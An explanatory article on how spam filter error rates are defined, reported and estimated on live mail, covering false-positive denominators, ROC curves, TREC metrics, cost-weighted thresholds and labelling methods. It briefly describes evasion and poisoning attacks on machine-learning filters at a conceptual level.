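# Measuring error rates and vulnerability to attack in deployed spam filters over time

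## What a spam filter's errors are and how they are counted

A spam filter is software that sorts incoming email, delivering legitimate mail and holding back spam, which is unwanted mail sent indiscriminately to large numbers of addresses. Filters make two kinds of error. They let some spam into the inbox, and they send some legitimate mail (mail the recipient wants or expects, which many papers call "ham") to a junk folder or lose it altogether. Anyone who runs, buys or tests a filter wants to know how often each error happens, but one day's errors can yield very different percentages depending on what the tester divides them by. The percentages also change over time, because ordinary mail changes from month to month and spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters.

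### How a message gets its verdict

A filter on a live mail system is usually a chain of checks. In Microsoft 365, the first check uses only the sender's reputation and blocks most spam, according to Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes*. The remaining mail goes through a malware scan, then any rules the customer's administrators have written, and finally content filtering, which examines the message itself. Mistakes at the first step are hard to find because a server that refuses mail there often keeps no text to examine later.

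Content filters typically give each message a score and treat it as spam if the score is above a fixed threshold, according to *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the field (Cormack, 2008). Microsoft calls its score the spam confidence level, which runs up to 9. It labels a message "spam" at 5 or 6 and "high confidence spam" at 7 to 9. By default, both kinds go to the recipient's junk folder, while suspected phishing goes to quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox. Administrators can choose harsher treatment, including silent deletion.

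A filter can apply several thresholds to one score. Microsoft's *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds* describes those on Exchange Server, which organisations run on their own machines. Messages scoring 5 or 6 go to the junk folder by default, and the server rejects anything at 7 or above with a notice to the sender. An administrator can also switch on a threshold for quarantine and another for deletion without notice. All of these outcomes count as treating the message as spam, but some do more harm than others when the message is legitimate. The recipient can recover a message from the junk folder, but if the server deletes it without notice, neither the sender nor the recipient learns that it is missing.

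### Two kinds of error, two rates

Testers borrow their vocabulary from medical diagnosis, where a "positive" result means that the test found what it was looking for. For a spam filter, a positive is a message that it treats as spam. Comparing the filter's verdict with the true label, the judgement of a person or another trusted source about what the message really was, gives four possible outcomes. (Getting true labels for live mail is a problem of its own.)

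Suppose a provider receives 600,000 spam messages and 400,000 legitimate ones in a day. Its filter hides one in every thousand legitimate messages and delivers one in every fifty spam messages.

| | Filter treats it as spam | Filter delivers it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 588,000 (true positives) | 12,000 (false negatives) | 600,000 |
| Legitimate mail | 400 (false positives) | 399,600 (true negatives) | 400,000 |

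The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that the filter treats as spam, here 400 of 400,000 legitimate messages, or 0.1%. The false-negative rate is the share of spam that the filter delivers, here 12,000 of 600,000 spam messages, or 2%. The remaining 98% is the catch rate.

Accuracy combines the two kinds of error into one figure, which hides how many of each a filter makes. The filter classified 987,600 of a million messages correctly, so its accuracy is 98.76%. A filter that caught all the spam but hid 12,400 legitimate messages would have the same accuracy, while losing 3.1% of the mail people wanted. *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (Graham-Cumming, 2005) illustrates this with a smaller test of 7,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. One filter misses 70 spam messages and loses 3 legitimate ones, while another catches all the spam but loses 73 legitimate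 messages. Both are 99.27% accurate, but people would almost certainly choose the first.

Cormack notes that delivered spam mostly does harm in proportion to its volume, with viruses and phishing as possible exceptions, so a simple proportion describes it fairly well. Hidden legitimate mail is rarer, and the harm varies much more from message to message. Losing a frequent-flier advertisement does little harm, but losing a message from one's spouse to come home right away could be serious. The 400 hidden messages in the example might all be newsletters, or they might include a job offer. Cormack accepts the false-positive rate as a reasonable first-order measure but warns that these failures are too rare and too varied for a proportion to capture the harm they do.

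### What happens when spam doubles

Suppose spam now doubles to 1,200,000 messages a day, while legitimate mail stays at 400,000 and the filter's error rate on each kind of mail stays the same.

| Measure | Divided by | 600,000 spam | 1,200,000 spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Legitimate mail | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| False-negative rate | Spam | 2% | 2% |
| Accuracy | All mail | 98.76% | 98.48% |
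| Spam share of the inbox | Delivered mail | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| False positives as a share of all mail | All mail | 0.04% | 0.025% |
| False positives as a share of flagged mail | Mail treated as spam | 0.07% | 0.03% |

Nothing about the filter has changed, yet users see an inbox with nearly twice the proportion of spam, and an operator who divides false positives by all mail can report an improvement of more than a third. The same 400 people are still missing a message. Writing *p* for the share of incoming mail that is spam, FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate, the two figures are:

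- spam share of the inbox = *p* × FNR / (*p* × FNR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR))
- false positives as a share of all mail = (1 − *p*) × FPR

Both formulas contain *p*, which depends on spammers rather than on the filter. As *p* rises, the second figure improves even though the inbox gets worse.

The spam share of the inbox is still useful because it describes what users see. Microsoft's *Accurate metrics* recounts how Hotmail, the company's consumer email service, estimated it by asking a random sample of users to sort their own mail. Microsoft's *A Common Set of Metrics, part 4* (2008) gives an extreme case. A user who receives 1,800 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones, behind a filter with a 99% catch rate, finds 18 spam messages among the 68 in the inbox, or 26%. To that user, the filter will seem less effective than its catch rate suggests. However, the measure is unreliable for comparing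 filters unless they receive similar mail.

### The argument over the denominator

The trade has long used "false-positive rate" loosely. Snyder (2003), in *Spam and statistics*, reported on a product test for the magazine *Network World* in which the testers had asked vendors to keep their false-positive rate below 1%. No vendor asked what the term meant. Snyder divided false positives by the number of messages a product had flagged as spam. By this definition, GFI MailEssentials had a false-positive rate of 56.3%, meaning that most of what it flagged was legitimate. Dividing by the number of legitimate messages instead gives 10.4% for the same product in the same test. Snyder's figure is useful for judging how far to believe the filter when it flags a message, but it depends on how much spam there was to flag.

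Vendors more often divided by all mail, or left the matter vague. Terry Zink, who worked on Microsoft's hosted filtering service, argued against this inside the company and in a series of blog posts from around 2007. Microsoft's *Why change the FP metrics?* sets out Zink's example of two filters:

- Filter A receives 100 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, and hides 5 of the legitimate ones. Divided by all mail, that is 0.45%.
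- Filter B receives 100 legitimate messages and 3,000 spam messages, and hides 7 of the legitimate ones. Divided by all mail, that is 0.23%.

Filter B's users lose 7% of the mail they wanted, compared with 5% for filter A's users, even though filter B looks about twice as good. Zink's point was that a person's legitimate mail stays fairly constant, coming from the same colleagues and newsletters, so people notice false positives relative to that mail rather than to the spam they never see.

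A later Microsoft post, *Rethinking the term "false positive SLA"*, examined the false positive rates that vendors advertised. One vendor promised no more than 1 false positive in a million messages, two others 1 in 333,333, and Microsoft itself 1 in 250,000, without saying what kind of messages. If 90% of mail is spam, 1 in a million messages is 1 in 100,000 legitimate messages. Zink attributed the practice of counting all messages to marketing, since the first company to count only legitimate ones would have to publish a figure that looked ten times worse.

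Zink quoted a fellow blogger's argument for measuring false positives as a share of all mail. The filter has to process every message, including spam, so the total reflects its whole workload. The blogger also argued that the market already measured false positives this way, which made arguments for doing otherwise "a bit academic". Zink agreed that this was the market's practice but thought it was time to change it. The total is also easy for an operator to count. Zink's own service could count the mail it blocked and delivered, but had trouble estimating how much of it was legitimate. But customers will read the resulting rate as their chance of losing a message, so workload and convenience seem like weak reasons to calculate it this way.

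Microsoft (2026) still follows this practice in its service agreement dated December 1, 2025, which defines a false positive as the ratio of legitimate business email wrongly identified as spam to all email processed. Microsoft owes customers a credit when the ratio exceeds 1 in 250,000. On the first day in the example, that limit would allow 4 false positives. Once spam doubles, it would allow 6 for the same amount of legitimate mail. Microsoft's *The other half of accurate metrics* (2007) proposed 1 in 100,000 legitimate messages as a minimum target, which would allow 4 on both days.

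The agreement's numerator is also narrow, because it excludes mail sent to the junk folder and mail that the sender checks blocked. Messages classified as ordinary spam go to the junk folder by default, so the agreement does not count an invoice wrongly sent there. If all 400 hidden messages in the example had gone to junk folders, the agreement's ratio would be zero.

These are good reasons to reserve the term "false-positive rate" for the share of legitimate mail that the filter hides in any way. It is the only one of these false-positive figures that stays the same when just the volume of spam changes.

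### Why live mail is harder than a fixed test set

The filter's two rates, assumed constant so far, vary on live mail. In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), Tom Fawcett complained that researchers mostly treated spam detection as static text classification, in which a program learns from a fixed collection of labelled messages and then sorts others like them. Fawcett argued that a working filter faces shifting proportions of spam, errors that do unequal and uncertain harm, changing content, and an opponent.

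The proportions of spam and legitimate mail shift a great deal. Fawcett combined another person's 2002 spam archive with a count of the legitimate messages Fawcett had saved that year, and got a weekly spam share between 67% and 99%. Those levels may be off, because they mix two people's mail and leave out legitimate messages that Fawcett deleted. But in a one-month record that Kristian Eide kept of his own mail while comparing filters, the daily spam share varied even more, from 32% to 90%. At the error rates in the example, an unchanged filter would leave such a user with an inbox that was 0.9% spam on the best day and about 15% on the worst.

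Fawcett pointed out that researchers don't know how much harm each kind of error does. A false negative is usually a slight irritation. A false positive may be critical if the system deletes the message, but is much more tolerable if the system only moves it to a folder that somebody checks. Fawcett also cites Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to read through their spam folders. Only the user can say how the two errors compare, and users differ, so choosing a threshold is as much a judgment about harm as a technical decision.

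Concept drift is change over time in the mail, or in what marks it as spam, that makes a trained filter less accurate. Fawcett tested which words appeared unusually often in each week of the 2002 spam archive. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" spiked in a single week, along with a wave of advance-fee fraud, and "christmas" spiked late in the year, while words such as "free" and "click" rose and fell throughout. In April 2003 spammers suddenly began to advertise playing cards of Iraq's most wanted men, then abruptly stopped. Fawcett measured vocabulary, not error rates, so the results are evidence that spam changes but don't show how much accuracy a filter loses if it fails to adapt.

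An evasion attack alters a spam message so that an already trained filter delivers it. Fawcett's examples include "v.ia.g.ra", words with invisible HTML comments in the middle, and padding with common English words that the reader never notices. A person can still read the advertisement, but a program that matches words may fail to detect it. Unlike ordinary drift, evasion is a change that somebody chooses because it defeats the filter. It directly affects the false-negative rate.

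In a poisoning attack, the attacker feeds the filter misleading training messages or user reports so that it learns to misclassify mail. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give a hypothetical example in *The security of machine learning*. A spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks at single words and ignores their order treats the two messages as identical. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it may later deliver the pitch. The attack requires the filter to retrain before the campaign starts, and it is likely to work less well for words that already strongly indicate spam.

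Some attacks aim to make a filter block mail that people want. Barreno and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which aim at false positives, from those that aim at false negatives. An attacker might send spam containing the vocabulary of normal correspondence, so that a filter retrained on it starts to hide normal correspondence. Users who notice may lose confidence in the filter and abandon it. In the example, an attack that raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% would hide 4,000 legitimate messages a day instead of 400, but accuracy would fall only from 98.76% to 98.4%.

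## Setting the threshold between lost mail and delivered spam

An operator can change both error rates by moving the threshold. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, adds up points for suspicious features of a message and by default treats a total above 5 as spam. Raising the threshold hides less legitimate mail but delivers more spam, and lowering it does the reverse. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, by a SpamAssassin developer, advises picking a value at which false positives are much rarer than false negatives, though it is harder to say how much rarer they should be.

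### Tracing the curve

Each threshold gives a filter one operating point, meaning one pair of error rates. To find all of them, a tester runs the filter over messages with known true labels, records the scores, and gradually lowers the threshold from above the highest score, where the filter catches no spam and blocks no legitimate mail. As the threshold passes each message, the catch rate rises if the message is spam, and the false-positive rate rises if it is legitimate. Plotting the catch rate against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection. A good filter's curve climbs steeply at first, because nearly all the highest-scoring messages are spam, and then flattens.

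Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, published such curves from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search and text-sorting software. The spam track tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on four collections totalling 318,482 messages. A toolkit gave each filter one message at a time, recorded its verdict and score, and then supplied the true label, as a perfectly attentive user would. The public collection mixed legitimate mail from the energy company Enron, released in a federal investigation, with spam that the organisers had altered to look as if Enron had received it. Each of the other three held the mail of one person, who kept it private.

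The best filter on the public collection came from Andrej Bratko of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. It used data compression to judge whether a message was more like known spam or known legitimate mail, based on which it compressed better alongside. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it missed 9.89% of the spam, and at 0.1%, it missed 1.78%.

### What a looser threshold buys

Here is what those two settings would do to a day's mail of 400,000 legitimate messages and 600,000 spam messages.

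| | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| False-negative rate | 9.89% | 1.78% |
| Legitimate messages hidden | 40 | 400 |
| Spam messages delivered | 59,340 | 10,680 |

The looser setting hides 360 more legitimate messages and stops 48,660 more spam messages, or about 135 for each extra message hidden. It therefore pays only if hiding one legitimate message costs less than delivering about 135 spam messages. With *p* for the share of incoming mail that is spam, the general rule is:

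- break-even cost ratio = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (fall in false-negative rate) / (rise in false-positive rate)

Here that is 1.5 × 8.11 / 0.09, or about 135, but the result depends on how much of the mail is spam. In Eide's record of his own mail, the daily spam share ranged from 32% to 90%, and the same two settings would break even at about 42 on the day with the lowest share and about 811 on the day with the highest. More spam makes a looser threshold easier to justify, even though that threshold still hides just as much legitimate mail.

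The figure of 135 is also an average over the whole move, and the number of spam messages stopped per legitimate message hidden falls quickly as the filter becomes stricter. At the threshold Bratko had set, the filter hid 0.23% of legitimate mail and missed 0.95% of spam. Moving from the 0.1% setting to that threshold would hide another 520 legitimate messages and stop another 4,980 spam messages, fewer than 10 for each legitimate message hidden. An operator who thinks a lost message is as bad as 50 delivered spam messages should accept the move to the 0.1% setting but go no further.

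These numbers are less reliable than they look. The public collection had 39,399 legitimate messages, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% is based on only about four errors. The filter also did much worse on the private collections, where it missed between 9.7% and 12.1% of the spam at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, according to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*. The testers found each threshold afterwards, using the true labels. An operator has to set the threshold before the mail arrives, and the actual false-positive rate may then drift from the intended one. The same calculation can be used for other filters, but the figure of 135 applies only to this one.

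### Reducing the curve to one number

People comparing filters usually want a single figure. TREC reported three, and each leaves something out.

The first, written (1-ROCA)%, is the area above the ROC curve as a percentage of the whole plot. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores lower than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Suppose three spam messages score 9, 8 and 4, and two legitimate ones score 6 and 1. There are six ways to pair a spam message with a legitimate one, and only the spam at 4 and the legitimate message at 6 are in the wrong order, so (1-ROCA)% is one sixth, or 16.7%. Bratko's filter achieved 0.019%, about one wrong pair in 5,000.

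The area above the ROC curve covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. DSPAM, an open-source filter, had an area of 0.77%, so given one spam message and one legitimate message, it scored the spam higher more than 99% of the time. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 88.8% of the spam. A few legitimate messages with very high scores barely change the area, but they can make a filter useless for anyone who needs to keep false positives rare.

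TREC's second measure, the false-negative rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, deals with this by covering only a setting that someone might choose. It is therefore of little use to an operator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.01% or 0.5%. It can also depend on very few messages. In the smallest private collection, from a person identified as S. B., 0.1% of the legitimate mail was about six messages.

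The third measure, lam%, averages the two error rates on the log-odds scale. The odds of an error are its rate divided by one minus its rate, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds:

- logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))
- lam% = logit⁻¹((logit(FPR) + logit(FNR)) / 2)

Lam% is the square root of the product of the two odds, converted back into a percentage. For Bratko's filter at the stricter setting, the odds are about 0.0001 and 0.110, which gives a lam% of about 0.33%. At the looser setting they are about 0.0010 and 0.0181, which gives about 0.42%. Lower is better, so the stricter setting scores better, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is to the operator. This is because lam% depends only on the two odds, and moving from the looser to the stricter setting cuts the odds of hiding a legitimate message tenfold while raising the odds of delivering a spam message only sixfold.

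Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes lam% as imposing no prior view of which error matters more. This is true in that halving the odds of either error has the same effect on lam%. But lam% still implies a relative weight for losing a legitimate message and delivering a spam message, and that weight changes along the curve. At the looser setting, halving the false positives would save 200 legitimate messages, and halving the odds of missing spam would stop about 5,300 spam messages. Treating these improvements as equal makes one legitimate message worth about 26 spam messages. At the stricter setting, the same arithmetic gives roughly 1,400. The relative harm of the two errors to an operator does not change like that when the threshold moves.

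Cormack ranked 17 filters on the public collection by all three measures. The table's first two columns of figures give each filter's error rates at its default threshold, and the remaining columns give its rank.

| Filter | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Rank by (1-ROCA)% | Rank by false-negative rate at 0.1% | Rank by lam% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratko's filter | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
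| dbacl | 0.51% | 0.93% | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| SpamAssassin (learning part only) | 0.25% | 1.29% | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| DSPAM | 1.04% | 0.99% | 11 | 15 | 9 |

Bogofilter ranked first by lam% mostly because of where its threshold was set. Its lam% was 0.30%, against 0.47% for Bratko's filter, but moving the threshold of Bratko's filter to a false-positive rate of 0.01% would have closed most of that gap. CRM114 came fifth by lam% even though it marked one legitimate message in 39 as spam. On S. B.'s mail, Bogofilter missed 73% of the spam and still came third of 53 by lam%, because it misclassified almost no legitimate mail. The three measures agree fairly well about which filters are good and which are very poor, as Cormack pointed out, but none of them is enough to determine which is best.

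### Putting a price on a hidden message

Another way to set the threshold is to state how much worse one error is than the other. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues assume that hiding a legitimate message is λ times as bad as delivering a spam message. If delivering a spam message counts as a loss of 1, and a message has probability *q* of being spam, then delivering it has an expected loss of *q* and hiding it has an expected loss of λ(1 − *q*). The filter should therefore hide the message when *q* is greater than λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 for a λ of 1, 0.9 for a λ of 9, and 0.999 for a λ of 999.

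Choosing a threshold based on the filter's probabilities works only if those probabilities are accurate. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006), in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, note that probabilities from Naive Bayes, a common method that treats each word as independent evidence, are particularly unreliable. They suggest setting the threshold by experiment, using mail the filter has not trained on.

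The same λ gives a cost-weighted error rate. With FP for the number of legitimate messages hidden, FN for the number of spam messages delivered, *L* for all legitimate messages and *S* for all spam:

- weighted error = (λ × FP + FN) / (λ × *L* + *S*)

With a large λ, this figure is tiny for almost any filter, and even for none. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. At a λ of 999, having no filter at all gives a weighted accuracy of 99.98%. They therefore divided the weighted error without a filter by the weighted error with one, and called the result the total cost ratio (TCR):

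- TCR = *S* / (λ × FP + FN)

A TCR below 1 means that users would be better off without the filter. At a λ of 999, one version of the filter caught 74% of the spam but hid two legitimate messages, for a TCR of 0.23. Another version caught 64% and hid no legitimate messages, for a TCR of 2.86. The test contained so little spam that hiding one legitimate message counted for more than missing all the spam, so the TCR mostly depended on whether the filter had hidden any legitimate mail.

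Applied to Bratko's filter and the example day's mail, TCR reverses its preference at the break-even point:

| λ | TCR, stricter setting | TCR, looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.1 | 42.0 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 135 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 999 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

SpamAssassin's developers have published TCR figures with their releases. They first set λ to 5, assuming that users could easily recover a message from a separate folder, and later raised it to 50 because some sites had begun to treat flagged mail more harshly, according to SpamAssassin's *Total Cost Ratio*. One release hid 9 of 29,452 legitimate messages and missed 688 of 27,908 spam messages, for a TCR of 24.5. The same page warns that a good TCR may come from very few false positives or from a very high catch rate, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. It also warns against comparing TCRs from collections with different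 proportions of spam. For example, in another set of results, from the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains SpamAssassin, the filter hid 0.63% of legitimate mail and missed 20.5% of the spam, for a TCR of 3.13. That collection had nearly three spam messages for every legitimate one. With the proportions of the first collection, the same error rates would give a TCR of about 1.86.

Nobody knows the right value of λ. Cormack and Lynam's *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* quotes Hidalgo's complaint from 2002 that there was no evidence for a hidden message being 9 times worse than a delivered spam message, or 999 times. In their TREC overview, Cormack and Lynam compare the two error rates to a car's deaths per 100 million kilometres and its litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. A designer wants both to be low, but adding them together makes no sense. Keeping the rates separate seems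 right for a published comparison, because its readers weigh the two errors differently. It is less helpful to an operator, who has to choose a threshold and so accepts some trade-off between the errors, even if nobody states it. VBSpam, an industry test, uses a fixed weight in its final score. SpamAssassin's developers also use TCR, but they mark the two separate percentages as "our favourite" in the Apache Software Foundation's *Measuring Spam Filter Accuracy*.

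Changing the threshold moves a filter along its curve, but training can improve the curve itself at low false-positive rates. Yih and colleagues point out that most learning methods treat both errors as equally bad, and that operators then impose a strict threshold on the result. They tried counting each legitimate training message several times. They also tried training one filter, discarding the messages it scored as unlikely to be spam, and training a second filter on the rest, so that the second was fitted to the hard cases near a strict threshold. They trained on 765,000 messages from Hotmail users and tested on 150,000 later ones. At the same low false-positive rate, their methods reduced missed spam by up to 20% with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word, and by up to 40% with Naive Bayes.

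### Eight months of one person's mail

Cormack and Lynam wanted to know what error rates a spam filter's user could expect. They took all the mail that one person, X, received between August 2003 and March 2004 (9,038 legitimate messages and 40,048 spam messages) and replayed it in its original order to six open-source filters, one of them in several configurations. As at TREC, which later adopted their method, each filter was given the true label immediately after it classified a message. The order matters because in a shuffled test, a filter trains on some messages from a burst of near-identical spam before it classifies the rest, so the test hardly measures how well it classifies the first one.

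Real users are less diligent than the simulated user, who corrected every error. With those corrections, SpamAssassin missed 1.51% of the spam. In its standard configuration, which gets no corrections, it missed 7.49% at the same false-positive rate.

| Filter | False-positive rate (95% interval) | False-negative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, corrected | 0.07% (0.02–0.14) | 1.51% (1.39–1.63) |
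| Bogofilter | 0.08% (0.03–0.16) | 6.63% (6.39–6.88) |
| SpamProbe | 0.34% (0.23–0.49) | 1.03% (0.93–1.14) |
| DSPAM | 1.28% (1.06–1.54) | 1.98% (1.84–2.12) |
| CRM114 | 3.26% (2.91–3.65) | 0.99% (0.90–1.09) |

The intervals show the range of true rates that fit the counts, if X's messages are a random sample of similar mail. SpamAssassin's false-positive rate is based on six hidden messages, and the top of its interval is seven times the bottom. The false-negative rate is based on 605 messages, and the top of its interval is less than a fifth higher than the bottom. The uncertainty about false positives is a problem for any weighted score. At a λ of 999, hidden mail could add anywhere from about 2,000 to 13,000 units to the score, a range much larger than the 605 units added by delivered spam. By the same kind of calculation, a tester would need about 30,000 legitimate messages without an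 error to show that a false-positive rate was below 0.01%.

Cormack and Lynam concluded that the choice of threshold explained most of the differences among four of the learning filters, including Bogofilter and SpamProbe. Comparing such filters at their default settings largely means comparing their developers' preferences. Choosing thresholds to maximise accuracy would have been worse. The threshold that was most accurate in hindsight would have cut SpamAssassin's missed spam from 1.51% to 0.49% but raised its false-positive rate from 0.07% to 1.62%. Over eight months, X would have received about 400 fewer spam messages but lost about 146 legitimate messages instead of 6.

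The study also includes a case where the area under the curve is misleading. SpamAssassin's standard configuration did better at low false-positive rates, where people actually run filters, than an uncorrected version that trained itself on all its own verdicts. But the two curves cross, and the uncorrected version had less area above its curve (0.82% against 1.00%), and so a better overall score.

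### Which message, which folder, which reader

The filters were more likely to hide some kinds of X's legitimate mail than others. Personal messages made up 51% of the legitimate mail, yet corrected SpamAssassin and Bogofilter hid none of them. Receipts, travel itineraries, passwords and other records of online transactions made up about 4%, but accounted for three of SpamAssassin's six false positives and three of Bogofilter's seven. SpamProbe hid eight messages of each kind, so it was roughly 13 times as likely to hide a transaction message as a personal one, though the 4% behind that ratio comes from a sample of only 352 messages. Advertising from companies X dealt with and first messages from strangers were also hidden disproportionately often. CRM114, a weaker filter, was less selective and hid 135 personal messages, about 3% of X's personal mail.

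Cormack and Lynam find this somewhat reassuring. They suggest that the messages most at risk are the less critical ones, and that many errors happen soon after someone signs up for a service, when the person is expecting mail and will look for it. That is plausible for newsletters but less reassuring for a travel itinerary or a first letter from a prospective client. They also point out that delivered spam can make people miss legitimate mail. X started using a filter in 2002 after overlooking two important messages that had arrived among bursts of spam.

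According to Cormack and Lynam's (2005) slides for the TREC meeting, *Overview of the TREC 2005 Spam Track*, the risk from a false positive depends on how likely the filter is to hide that type of message, how likely the recipient is to miss it once hidden, and how much the message matters. The operator's choice of what to do with suspected spam mainly affects whether anyone recovers the message. Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed a λ of 999 for silent deletion. For a system that returns a suspected message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, they proposed 9, or even 1 if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's trouble. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* adds the mildest option, a filter that flags a message and leaves it in the mailbox. Junk folders and quarantines fall between deletion and flagging, depending on how often people look at them. In SpamAssassin's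 code for calculating TCR, the Apache Software Foundation describes its default λ of 50 as roughly right for an "infrequently-read folder".

This is a good reason to use two thresholds, as Exchange Server does. With Bratko's filter, the server could reject everything above the stricter threshold, which would be 540,660 spam messages and 40 legitimate ones. The senders of the legitimate messages would get a notice and could try another way. Another 48,660 spam messages and 360 legitimate ones fall between the two thresholds. The break-even λ for these is 135, so sending them to a junk folder makes sense if λ is about 50 there, but deleting them at a λ of 999 does not.

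Even a carefully chosen threshold won't give every user the same error rates. In Cormack and Lynam's TREC results, Bratko's filter at its original threshold hid 0.16% of the legitimate mail in one collection and 1.52% in another. Bogofilter missed 6.5% of X's spam and 73% of S. B.'s. Part of the difference comes from training, since each filter learned from the mail it was sorting and S. B. had received only 775 spam messages. Users also get different kinds of mail, so a shared filter that hides 0.1% of legitimate messages overall may hide a much larger share for someone who gets mostly receipts and newsletters than for someone who writes mostly to colleagues.

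Users also disagree about what spam is. Yih and colleagues report that 20%, 50% or 80% of the Hotmail users who labelled the same message might call it spam. Some had made a mistake, while others had never asked for a newsletter that the rest had subscribed to. If 200 of a message's 1,000 recipients consider it spam, a shared filter that gives it one score will make 200 errors by delivering it or 800 by hiding it, so no threshold can produce fewer than 200 errors. Chang, Yih and McCann, in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, found that even an optimal filter performs poorly on such messages unless it accounts for each user's preferences, and they designed a small model of those preferences to work alongside the shared filter.

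## Finding out the true error rates on live mail

Every calculation so far assumes we know which messages were spam. A live mail system records only its own verdicts, so its operator has to get true labels from recipients, from addresses that only spammers write to, or from senders whose mail has gone missing. Each source covers only part of the mail, which biases the estimated error rates up or down.

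### Asking recipients

Hotmail had users grade their own mail to estimate both the spam in their inboxes and the filter's false positives. According to Microsoft's *How to measure False Positive rates*, it periodically sent each grader a copy of one of their own messages to judge. If the grader answered "non-spam" and the filter had labeled the message spam, Hotmail counted a false positive. A random sample like this is probably the best source of labels, because it can cover both hidden and delivered mail and the judge is the person the message was meant for. It still misses any mail the server refused. People who agree to grade may also get different mail from people who don't, which could bias either rate up or down.

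Zink could not copy this method for Microsoft's business customers. Office workers did not want to grade mail every day, and the method raised privacy problems.

Clicks on "spam" and "not spam" buttons give the operator a huge number of free reports, but users don't report errors they fail to notice or don't bother to correct. If the operator counts every unreported message in the inbox as legitimate, the false-negative rate comes out too low. Spam reports can also make the rate too high, because subscribers often use the spam button to unsubscribe from newsletters they signed up for, according to Validity's *2026 Email Deliverability Benchmark Report* (2026). Spammers can also file false reports as part of a poisoning attack.

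"Not spam" clicks are even rarer, because users have to open the junk folder to make them. On the example day, the filter hides 400 of the 400,000 legitimate messages it receives, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If users rescue one hidden message in ten, the operator sees only 40 clicks and calculates a rate of 0.01%.

Before Zink built a measuring system, the team took a rise in spam submissions as a sign that its filter was getting worse. In Microsoft's *The nuances of measuring spam effectiveness*, Zink says these impressions were rarely wrong but calls the evidence "strictly anecdotal", and hardly anyone outside the team trusted it. Submissions can also rise because spammers are sending more, even if the filter's error rates stay the same.

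### Honeypots, trusted senders and appeals

A honeypot is an address that an operator sets up only to attract spam. Everything that arrives should be spam, so the operator can measure the catch rate without asking for anyone's consent or reading the mail. Microsoft's *Measuring spam effectiveness* recommends setting up a few hundred, retiring them every few months, and checking that no "gray mail", which some people want and others don't, has leaked in. Leaked newsletters make the catch rate look too low, because the filter is right to deliver them. A bigger worry is that honeypots may attract a different mix of spam than real users get. They are likely to collect mass mailings and miss a fraud written for one company's accounts department. If mass mailings are easier to catch, the honeypot figure will overstate the filter's catch rate on real users' mail. Honeypots can't measure false positives,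 because they receive no legitimate mail.

Zink proposed measuring false positives with lists of trusted sending addresses. If everything from a listed server is legitimate, every message from it that the filter treats as spam is an error. In Zink's example, three listed servers sent 327 messages and the filter treated 40 as spam. That is a false-positive rate of 12.2%, though Zink's post gives 13.9% because it divides by the 287 delivered messages instead of all 327. The test works only if the filter judges this mail without knowing that the sender is on the list.

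Spam from a listed server would inflate the estimate, so Zink suggested comparing several independently compiled lists to spot a bad one. Zink acknowledged that plenty of good mail comes from servers that no list can include, but expected large samples from several lists to average this out. That seems too optimistic, because every list over-represents established senders with good records, whose mail a filter is less likely to block. Adding lists therefore makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

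Administrators of business systems can submit messages that the filter got wrong, and senders can appeal when their mail bounces. These reports can reveal mail that the server refused outright. But somebody must first notice that a message is missing, so dividing the number of appeals by the volume of legitimate mail understates the false positive rate. The rules for appeals further limit which errors are reported. In 2024 Google told bulk senders that it would not offer "mitigations" for delivery problems to anyone with a user-reported spam rate above 0.3%, or without the required authentication and one-click unsubscribing.

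Zink also tried to estimate delivered spam without labels. Microsoft looked back over twelve weeks for the day when the service delivered the least mail. It used that day's total as the baseline for legitimate mail on a weekday, and assumed a third as much for each weekend day. It counted anything delivered above the baseline as spam. The method assumes that no spam was delivered on the baseline day, so it tends to understate delivered spam. Suppose that day's deliveries were 399,600 legitimate messages and 5,400 spam messages. On the example day, when the filter delivers 411,600 messages, the method would put spam at 1.6% of the inbox instead of the true 2.9%. If legitimate mail grew, the method would count the growth as spam.

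### Why hidden mail is harder to count

Recipients can recognise spam that reaches their inbox, but they may not know about legitimate mail that the filter has put in a folder few people read. If the server refused a message outright, there may be no text left to judge.

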